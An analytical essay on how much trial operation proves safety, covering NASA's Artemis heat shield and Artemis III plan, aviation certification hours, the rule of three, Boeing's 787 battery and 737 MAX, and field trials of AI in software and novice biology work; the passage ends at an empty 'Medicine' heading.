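In November 2022 NASA sent its Orion capsule around the Moon with nobody aboard. Orion re-enters the atmosphere at about 11 km a second, and its heat shield protects it by charring and slowly wearing away. Engineers later found that pieces of the charred layer had broken off in more than 100 places, which their models had not predicted.

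NASA took two years to explain why the charred layer of Orion's heat shield had cracked. Orion returns by dipping into the atmosphere, rising and dipping in again, which helps it reach a chosen landing site. Between the dips the heating eased, but the material below the surface was still giving off gas. The charred layer was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. Tests before the flight missed the fault because engineers had heated samples more strongly than the real re-entry did. Strong heating makes the char porous, so the gas escaped and the samples passed.

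The capsule for Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with a crew, already had its heat shield installed. The Miami Herald reports that NASA kept the shield and changed the return trajectory so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields as a NASA engineer, publicly argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it on an untested trajectory, and should not put people behind that shield. NASA replied that it had reproduced the cracking on the ground, and that the Artemis I cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature despite the damage. The safety panel broadly sided with NASA, expressing "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*.

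Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026 and returned safely, but one safe return does little to settle the argument. Suppose that before the flight, an observer thought it equally likely that the critics were right and the chance of disaster was 10%, or that NASA was right and it was 0.1%. After the landing, that observer should still give the critics' view a probability of 47%. The recovered heat shield is much better evidence, because engineers can compare where and how much it cracked with what they had predicted.

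### Thirteen firsts

NASA originally planned to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole on the next flight, Artemis III. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gave a partial list of thirteen things NASA and its contractors would have to do for the first time, on that mission or in the demonstrations before it. The lander, a version of SpaceX's Starship, would need about 15 other launches to fuel it, and nobody had yet transferred that kind of fuel between spacecraft in orbit. Orion would dock with the lander in lunar orbit. The crew would then land, walk on the surface in new spacesuits and take off again in a vehicle that had never carried people.

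The panel advised NASA to consider spreading this work over several missions. It also linked the overloading to how rarely NASA flew. When launches are years apart, teams lose practice and managers put too much into each mission. The panel therefore wanted at least one Artemis launch a year.

NASA kept the plan for two more years. In September 2025 the panel said the Starship lander was years late, and on December 19 it announced in a public meeting that it would recommend re-examining Artemis III. In its annual report, released on February 25, 2026, the panel criticised the "stacking of firsts" and concluded that the mission as planned "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety", according to SpaceQ. The panel thought SpaceX probably could not have the lander ready within the next few years.

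Two days later NASA changed the plan. Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with one or both of the commercial landers, and Artemis IV would make the landing in 2028. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December, compared this with the 1960s, telling reporters "We didn't go right to Apollo 11," according to Aerospace America.

The report is very unlikely to have caused the change, because two days is too short to redesign a mission. Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence and said NASA had already been on the path to change. But NASA had known the panel's view since the 2023 report and had heard it again in public two months before the announcement. The new plan also spreads out the first-time operations and schedules more frequent flights, both of which the panel had asked for.

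But NASA had other reasons to change, since the landers were late, fuel leaks and other faults had delayed Artemis II, and the agency feared that China would land first. The advice had been available for two years before Isaacman arrived, and NASA acted on it about two months after he did. The panel probably helped define the problem and made the change easier to defend, but it took a new administrator to make it. The panel had not proposed an Earth-orbit flight or any other specific redesign.

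### What Artemis III will test

NASA (2026) describes a 14-day flight with four astronauts. Blue Origin will first launch a test version of its Blue Moon lander, which can wait in orbit for up to 30 days. Orion will then launch on NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) rocket and stay docked with Blue Moon for about two days. SpaceX will then launch a Starship for a second docking of up to two hours. Orion's software will control the joined craft during the first docking, and Starship's software will control them during the second, so engineers can compare the two approaches.

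| Part of a landing mission | Tested on Artemis III | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Orion docks with a lander | Yes, with test versions of both | Docking near the Moon |
| Astronauts work inside the lander | Up to two enter Blue Moon | Nobody enters Starship |
| Starship refuels in orbit | No | All of it |
| The lander touches down and takes off | No | Uncrewed demonstrations at the Moon, then Artemis IV |
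| Astronauts use the new spacesuit | Only a dummy with the suit's mass | Wearing it |
| Orion's redesigned heat shield | At the speed of a return from Earth orbit | At the speed of a return from the Moon |

A first docking is safer in Earth orbit than at the Moon, where the crew would be days from home. NASA's Lori Glaze points out in Scientific American's *Artemis III sets up a high‑stakes test of rival moon landers* that a crew in Earth orbit can get back quickly if something goes wrong.

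But a capsule returning from Earth orbit enters the atmosphere at about 7.8 km a second, compared with 11 from the Moon, so it has about half the energy per kilogram. Daleo notes in *NASA Shares New Details on Artemis III Pre-Lunar Landing Mission* that this leaves the new shield untested at lunar-return speed before Artemis IV. Ground tests missed the problem that damaged the Artemis I shield, and it appeared only on the return from the Moon. If the new shield has a similar fault, it could first appear when the crew is returning from the landing. In 1967 NASA tested the Apollo shield at close to lunar-return speed with nobody aboard.

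NASA chose the low orbit for Artemis III to save its last rocket stage of the type that sent Artemis II toward the Moon, which it plans to use on Artemis IV, according to Ars Technica's *NASA provides some details about Artemis III, but hard decisions remain* (2026). Artemis III will carry a dummy stage instead. With a working stage, Orion could in principle have climbed much higher and re-entered the atmosphere faster, as Apollo 4 did. NASA has since started preparing a second type of upper stage that could also launch Artemis IV, which weakens the case for saving the old one. However, the new stage has yet to fly on this rocket.

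NASA's published plans don't include a separate price for the extra flight. In 2022 NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost about $4.1 billion, excluding development. That is about 27 times the cost of Deep Space 1. The figure is only a rough guide to the cost of Artemis III, because that flight will have no working upper stage but will involve two test landers. NASA cancelled a multibillion-dollar upgrade to the SLS when it added the flight, according to Bloomberg Government's *NASA Shakes Up Moon Mission With More Tests, Scrapped Upgrade* (2026), so the programme as a whole may not cost more. The flight is low-cost only compared with losing a crew at the Moon, and it puts four other astronauts at risk.

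### Where the plan stands

In October 2026 officials said Artemis III was on track to launch in mid-2027, with a practice fuelling of the rocket around the end of 2026, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Wall (2026) reported the same day, in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, that NASA had not announced a firm date. In April Isaacman had told a House subcommittee that the lander companies could be ready in late 2027.

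The difference of a few months matters because NASA still intends to land in 2028. Isaacman expects the flight to lead to changes in hardware, software and procedures, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). New software might take a few months. The fault in the Artemis I heat shield took two years to explain, so if NASA found a similar one in late 2027, it would have to either miss 2028 or fly without understanding the fault. NASA should say before the flight which results would postpone the landing.

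NASA will not choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until testing makes the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). But the comparison will be uneven because astronauts will enter only one of the landers.

The landing plan has also changed since NASA designed the trial. NASA (2026) now says that Starship would meet Orion and then carry it toward the Moon, while Blue Moon would get there using separate transfer stages. These changes are meant to simplify the landing mission, but they add operations that the docking tests only partly cover. NASA has also ordered a second, lighter spacesuit for the first moonwalks.

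In an interview reported in Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026), Isaacman said he did not care at the moment whether the landers were ready, and that what mattered was launching big rockets at least once a year. The panel had also asked for yearly launches. A flight without landers would still give the launch teams practice, but it would not test docking, and NASA could not count it as a rehearsal like Apollo 9.

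### Spacing out first-time operations

Mueller put as many new things as possible on one flight, and the safety panel objected when NASA planned to do the same on the original Artemis III. Both positions make sense, because the early Saturn V flights carried no crew, so if a stage failed, NASA would lose only a rocket. The Artemis III crew would have depended on a long series of new operations, and nobody could have rescued them if the lander could not take off from the Moon.

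Suppose a crew depends on thirteen new operations, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal failure. The chance that at least one kills the crew is 12%. If earlier trials cut the risk of eight of them to 0.1% each, that chance falls to just under 6%.

Moving the operations to separate flights doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. If each operation still carried a 1% risk of killing the crew, NASA would face the same 12% in total, spread over several crews, plus the ordinary danger of the extra launches and landings. Spacing them out helps when a failure is easier to survive in the earlier setting, or when engineers use the result of one flight to make the next one safer. An extra crewed flight with a 1% risk saves lives on balance only if it lowers the combined risk of the later flights by more than one percentage point, assuming crews of the same size.

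NASA should therefore combine new operations on uncrewed flights, and let a crew depend on a new operation only when there is no safer place to try it first. The gap between flights must also be long enough for engineers to fix the problems they find, but it should not be much longer because, as the panel warned, teams that rarely fly lose their skill. When these two needs conflict, NASA can keep launching less dangerous missions while it postpones the one that depends on the repair.

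### Anomalies explained away

A trial can also make a programme more dangerous if managers take survival as proof of safety. Rubber seals closed the joints in the Shuttle's boosters, and from the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of them. Every Shuttle returned safely, so managers gradually accepted the erosion as normal. They claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion was only a third as deep as it would have to be for a seal to fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning because the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

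On the evening before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, the company that made the boosters debated whether cold weather would weaken the seals. Its engineers compared only the flights on which seals had been damaged, and saw no clear pattern because some of those launches had been warm. NASA launched the next morning, which was far colder than any earlier shuttle launch. A seal failed and seven people died. The commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage in the comparison. It found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

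The record of a trial should therefore state both whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it behaved as engineers had predicted. Artemis I completed its mission, but its heat shield did not behave as predicted, and NASA investigated the shield before it put a crew on Orion. Starliner also completed its 2022 flight despite thruster failures that nobody had predicted, and thrusters failed again when there were people aboard. The cause may not have been the same, but a docking and a safe landing could not show that the thrusters were sound. If engineers can neither reproduce a fault on the ground nor explain it, the next flight should not carry a crew.

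## Setting how much trial operation is enough: the practice of aviation regulators

NASA decides flight by flight whether a spacecraft is ready for a crew. Aviation regulators deal with too many aircraft to do that, so they write minimum amounts of testing into law. In the United States, a manufacturer must fly a new jet as an airline would for at least 300 hours. This trial is far too short to show that the jet meets the same regulator's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

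### Expanding the envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Before a new design flies, engineers can only predict the limits of that range. Test pilots therefore start well inside the predicted limits and move outward in small steps, a process called envelope expansion.

One danger they look for is flutter. Above a certain speed, air flowing over a wing or tail can amplify its vibrations until it breaks. The pilot holds a chosen speed and jolts the controls, and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If it fades as predicted, the pilot flies slightly faster. If it lingers, they stop and find out why while the aircraft is still below the speed at which flutter starts.

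The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires a manufacturer to suspend these tests if its test pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if a known defect would make further flying unduly hazardous or its data meaningless. The pilot, who would be hurt in an accident, can therefore halt the tests by refusing to fly. The manufacturer may resume only after showing that it has corrected the problem.

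Testing in small steps protects a crew only when trouble builds up gradually. In October 1963 a prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a British airliner with its tailplane mounted on top of the fin, crashed during stall tests, killing all seven people aboard. The aircraft had reached an angle steep enough for turbulent air from the wing to engulf the tailplane, and the pilots could no longer push the nose down. Even a small increase in angle can be enough to cause this kind of sudden loss of control.

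### Hours written into law

Once the manufacturer knows the aircraft's limits, it must test whether the aircraft keeps working in everyday use, a stage called function and reliability flying. US rules require at least 300 hours for aircraft with turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours for all others. ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair firms, quotes both figures in its training material and notes that the law requires "reasonable assurance" of reliability, not technical certainty. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same minimums.

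Gliders and the lightest propeller aircraft with piston engines are exempt. Turbine aeroplanes of 6,000 pounds or less were exempt too until 2011, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, extended the rule to them because the technology had advanced.

Under European guidance, as quoted by the training company Sassofia (2023), at least 150 of the 300 hours should be flown on a single aircraft built to the production standard. The manufacturer should fly it on a continuous schedule, as though it were in service, across a representative range of weather and airfields. Concentrating the hours on one aircraft helps reveal faults caused by wear. For example, a pump that fails after 100 hours would go undetected if 300 aircraft each flew for one hour.

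An airline must also run trials if it operates an aircraft type with substantially altered engines or flight characteristics. US federal regulations normally require at least 50 hours of proving tests for each kind of operation the airline plans, including flights into airports along its routes (eCFR). The airline may not carry ordinary passengers during these tests.

Boeing accepted a much longer trial for the 777 in exchange for permission to fly it far from airports from its first day of service. A twin-engined airliner crossing an ocean must always be able to reach an airport on one engine. Regulators had normally let a new twin fly far from airports only after airlines had built up a record with it over a year or more. The FAA's special conditions for the 777 included 1,000 flights that imitated airline use. The tests also included eight flights of three hours on a single engine. In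 May 1995, a week before the aircraft's first commercial flight, the FAA allowed it to fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport.

### Drones and air taxis

The FAA has made trial operation the main route to approval for small drones, allowing manufacturers of low-risk drones to demonstrate durability and reliability in flight. It first proposed to base the amount of testing on how many people live where the drone would fly. The final criteria (FAA, 2022) base it on the limits of the operating environment that the manufacturer describes in its application. Population can still affect the amount of testing, because a manufacturer that wants to fly over a city has to include this in its description.

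The FAA also reconsidered what it was testing, because a drone's safety depends on its ground equipment as well as the aircraft. ASTM's industry standard, *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), assumes that the manufacturer has finished designing the drone and is testing a "stable and controlled system". This assumption follows the spaceflight engineers' rule "test what you fly".

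A presidential order of June 2025 created the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program for electric air taxis that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). State and local governments work with manufacturers to fly them on real missions. As AIN's *FAA eVTOL Integration Pilot Program Flips the Script on AAM Certification* (2026) points out, these are commercial cargo and medical flights, made before the FAA has certified the aircraft or finished the permanent rules. According to the FAA's *The eIPP*, the programme does not let manufacturers bypass certification, and each aircraft must already be going through the formal process. The programme will run for three years from the start of its first project, until about July 2029.

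AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes the programme as of December 1, 2026. Its eight projects covered 28 states, and aircraft had flown in about a dozen of them. The first mission, in July, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. In late August, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft in Louisiana made the programme's first flights with nobody aboard. But the FAA had not certified any eVTOL, and nobody had yet bought a ticket to fly on one. Joby and Archer, two leading developers, had postponed their first passenger operations to 2027 (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, November 2026).

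Carrying cargo before passengers limits the possible harm, though people living under the routes are still at risk. The FAA wants the data to inform its rules, but its summary of the programme sets no minimum number of flight hours. Much of the flying that AIN describes used aircraft that need a runway, including the one that carried the heart. Regulators can learn about charging, scheduling and automation from those flights, but very little about vertical take-off.

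### The rule of three

A simple piece of arithmetic shows what a trial without failures can establish. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn).

To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n hours without a failure, we set this probability to 5%. Then λn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so λ is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. They can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running n hours without a failure.

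By this rule, 300 hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one per 100 hours, and 150 hours show only that it is probably below one per 50 hours. The 777's 1,000 flights could rule out a failure rate above about one per 333 flights.

| True rate of a fault, per hour | Chance that it appears in a 300-hour trial | Clean hours needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
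| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00003% | 3 billion |

The last row gives the target for catastrophic failures, which normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people. One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340,000 years to log 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to log the same total.

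The 777's trial was far too short to show that its engines met even a much easier target. For flights up to three hours from an airport, regulators wanted no more than about 1 engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Showing this would take 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown. Even if Boeing's 1,000 flights had averaged five hours, the plane's two engines would have run for a combined total of only 10,000 hours. The approval also depended on ground tests of the engines and on design work to remove the causes of earlier shutdowns.

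The rule applies equally to flights, users or, for self-driving cars, miles. If 3,000 people use a product and none suffers a serious injury, the rate of serious injury is probably below 1 in 1,000 users. But the rule assumes that the trial resembles later use, that someone would notice a failure, and that the rate stays constant. The rate does not stay constant if a part wears out, and adding hours to a trial does not make it more like later use.

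### Working back to a number of hours

A regulator can work backwards from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose it will tolerate one serious injury per 100,000 flight hours from a delivery drone. If one crash in 1,000 injures somebody over farmland, the regulator can accept a crash every 100 hours and should ask for 300 crash-free hours. If one crash in 50 injures somebody over a suburb, it can accept a crash only every 2,000 hours and should ask for 6,000 crash-free hours. These figures are invented, but they show why the FAA first thought of tying test hours to population density.

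Some good products will fail a trial of this length. A drone ten times as reliable as the regulator demands still has a 26% chance of crashing at least once. The regulator can fail fewer good products by making the trial 58% longer and allowing one crash, which gives the same 95% confidence. The same drone would then pass 92% of the time instead of 74%. The regulator has to choose between the two versions before the trial starts.

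If engineers fix a fault after 250 hours of trial operation, they have changed the system, so strictly the count of hours should start again. In practice, a regulator might carry over the hours for parts that the repair could not affect, but the manufacturer should have to justify this.

### Why software cannot pass by running longer

Although software doesn't wear out, years of operation are not enough to show that a program meets the most demanding safety targets. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A faulty program contains its faults from the start, and it fails when it happens to receive an input from the outside world that triggers one. Failures therefore arrive at random, and the exponential formula applies.

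Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

They then considered three possible solutions. The first was to extrapolate from how the failure rate drops as testers find and fix faults. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from one program cut its chance of failing on a given input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond any data, which nobody could check.

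Testing faster than real time can also work for a system that acts rarely. If a program received one input a month and each test case took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the target in 16 days. But flight control software takes ten or more inputs every second and usually needs nearly all its computer's speed to keep up, leaving little room to speed up the tests. Somebody must also check that each answer is right.

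The last proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that joint failures could be a thousand times more frequent than if they were independent and still not appear in a century of testing.

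They concluded that engineers must either accept more modest targets or stop claiming to have proved the severe ones by experiment, and liked neither option. Others working on the problem have mostly agreed about the limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advises giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, defends measurement where it is feasible, showing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore also warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

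### Adding evidence from outside the trial

The usual reply to this arithmetic is that nobody judges an aircraft by its trial alone. Engineers also know how they built it, what reviewers found and how similar designs have behaved. They can use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with trial hours.

Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and expect it to fail about once in 1,000 hours if it does have one. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the fault exists falls from 10% to 0.55%. The average chance of failure in the next hour is then about 1 in 180,000, whereas the rule of three alone gives only an upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

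The improvement depends on what kind of fault the reviewers fear. If a faulty program would fail only once in a million hours, the same 3,000 clean hours lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 9.97%. The expected failure rate is now lower, at about 1 in 10 million per hour, but that figure comes almost entirely from what the reviewers believed before the trial, so it would be misleading for a developer to present it as a trial result.

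Engineers can make better use of outside evidence by designing the system so that no single part needs an extremely low failure rate. Suppose a complex main controller fails in 1 in 10,000 emergencies, a rate that testing can establish. A second controller does only the critical task and is simple enough that engineers can try to prove it correct. If they estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains any fault, the chance that both controllers fail in a given emergency is at most 1 in 10 million. This calculation avoids the assumption that made the voting scheme unreliable, because the second number is the chance that a fault exists, which does not depend on which emergency arises. Its weakness is that the 1 in 1,000 estimate again comes from judgment.

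Aircraft certification relies on the same kind of reasoning. Manufacturers list the ways each part can fail, estimate how often each failure will happen, and calculate how often failures would combine to cause a catastrophe. That analysis produces the figure of one in a billion, which no one can check directly.

Trial hours are useful because the list may be incomplete. Suppose a new design has 20 faults that nobody predicted, each of which appears about once in 1,000 hours. A 300-hour trial will almost certainly expose at least one of them, and about five on average. Engineers also learn from each discovery that their analysis missed something. The trial will probably miss the other fifteen, along with almost every rarer fault. So a regulator should require trial hours to find unexpected faults, but should not accept those hours as proof that a disaster is rare. Two failures at Boeing show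 what happens when the rest of the evidence is weak.

### The 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later the same model of battery failed on another 787 in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet. This account comes mainly from *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation of the Boston fire.

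Boeing had calculated that a battery cell would vent, or burst open and release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. If Boeing's rate had been right, the chance of two events so soon would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design by the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. Those cells may have run for long enough to support it. Each aircraft battery has eight cells, so by the rule of three the estimate needed about 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which the industrial cells would have supplied in about two years. But they were not used in aeroplanes, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the demands on the two kinds of cell or of their operating environments. It noted that only the aircraft cells experienced changes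 in altitude.

Boeing also assumed that if one cell short-circuited and overheated, the others would not overheat too. It based this on a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of an early version of the battery. Only that cell vented. After the fires, investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

| Test | Battery case electrically grounded, as in the aircraft? | Temperature | Did other cells overheat? |
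|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 50–59°F | No |
| NTSB's contractor | Yes | 52–57°F | No, but a surge of current melted the ground wire |
| NTSB's contractor | No | 158°F, the battery's maximum | Yes, all of them |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | No | 86°F | No |

The 2006 test was therefore run in about the mildest conditions of the six. The later formal qualification tests included overcharging and external short circuits, but none drove a cell into the uncontrolled overheating that occurred in Boston. The FAA did not ask for such a test. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

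More flying would have been a slow way to find the fault. It occurred in service about once in 26,000 hours, so a 300-hour trial had roughly a 1% chance of encountering it. After the fires, Boeing flew a 787 fitted with extra instruments, and the battery behaved normally. On the ground, the NTSB's contractor chilled a battery to freezing point and drew the heavy current needed to start the aircraft's auxiliary engine. Over 14 cycles, metal rivets in one cell reached 315°F, hot enough to melt the layer that separates the electrodes. Investigators thought to test a cold battery because all the failed ones came from aircraft based in Tokyo, where it was winter.

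Batteries had already failed during development. One caught fire during testing at a supplier's building in 2006, probably after a short circuit inside a cell, and another vented in 2009. Boeing and its suppliers redesigned the battery each time, mainly to prevent overcharging and excessive discharge. The accidents revealed problems that the analysis had missed, as trials are supposed to, but engineers fixed the causes they understood best.

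To return the aircraft to service, Boeing changed the battery to make short circuits less likely and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke outside. With the enclosure, showing that the aircraft is safe no longer requires proving that a cell almost never fails.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly moved the tail to push the nose down.

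Flight testing helped create the danger. MCAS originally worked only in high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, which nobody had predicted. Boeing fixed this by extending MCAS to those conditions and letting it move the tail about four times as far, but the change introduced a worse fault.

Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots would cope if MCAS acted by mistake. According to a September 2019 safety recommendation report by American investigators, engineers made the tail move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots countered it. But the engineers did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause this in real life. A failed sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one clear problem to solve, while the crews who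 died had several at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

If sensors fail once in 100,000 hours, trial flights would have been very unlikely to include a failure, as the table of fault rates shows. Engineers can instead cause the failure deliberately in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. Regulators should therefore require a list of failures to induce, each with all its side effects, in addition to a set number of trial hours.

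Even that would not prove that pilots can be relied on. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. By the rule of three, about 300 crews would have to handle the failure correctly to show that fewer than 1 in 100 would get it wrong, and a test programme might use a handful. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and acts only once each time they both report a high nose, so the crew no longer has to counteract the software when a single sensor fails.

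## What field trials of AI have shown that laboratory tests had not

Laboratory tests of AI models, like Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, tend to leave out difficulties people meet in real use. Most are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that measure what a model can do when an expert has already stated the problem clearly and will check the answer. A field trial measures what happens when people use the model in their own work, or when it operates among them. Researchers have run such trials in software, biology, medicine and driving. Experts forecast the results of two of these trials and were badly wrong both times.

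### Software

In the experiment described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later tried the same comparison on ordinary work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a computerised coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they wrote the list before the toss, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several. METR paid them $150 an hour and the tasks averaged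 two hours, so their pay totalled about $74,000, roughly a two-thousandth of the cost of Deep Space 1.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read the trial's design predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) of 2% to 39%. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, so a firm that relied on its staff's opinion of these tools would have been misled.

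Both trials may be right. A web server is a small program written from scratch, and the model's training data probably included many like it. METR's developers were changing projects they already knew, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. They also had better tools than the programmers in the earlier experiment, so the setting probably explains more of the difference in results than the model does. Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other kinds of work or to later models.

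METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR calls even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks the true saving is larger, because the missing people and tasks were probably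 those that AI helped most.

Other, less rigorous evidence suggests the same. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the first trial's developers had been, reported less benefit than any other group. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that researchers at Anthropic now get more than twice as much done, assuming that each line of code is as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Epoch AI studied OpenAI's public Codex project, using AI models to estimate how long the work would take an experienced developer without AI. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work.

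The slowdown measured in early 2025 probably no longer applies to most developers. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much faster AI now makes them, because none of the newer sources has an intact comparison group.

### Biology

AI companies and governments worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps a beginner with real equipment.

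In an eight-week trial, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that model parts of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Together, participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, 46 times as long as the developers worked in METR's first trial.

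Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the chance of success by a quarter or more than double it. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. People with AI did get further on average, and a larger share of them than of people without AI completed each of 21 of the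 22 intermediate steps tracked.

The comparison group changed the meaning of some results. On the first core task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Far more people succeeded without AI than the researchers had expected, and the 69% would have looked alarming without that comparison.

The trial also exposed problems that written tests miss. Beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

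A real attempt would be harder than the trial, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. But newer models and more skilled users might achieve more, and Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A regulator can use the result to reject the claim that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent virologists, but not to conclude that later models are safe.

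### Medicine

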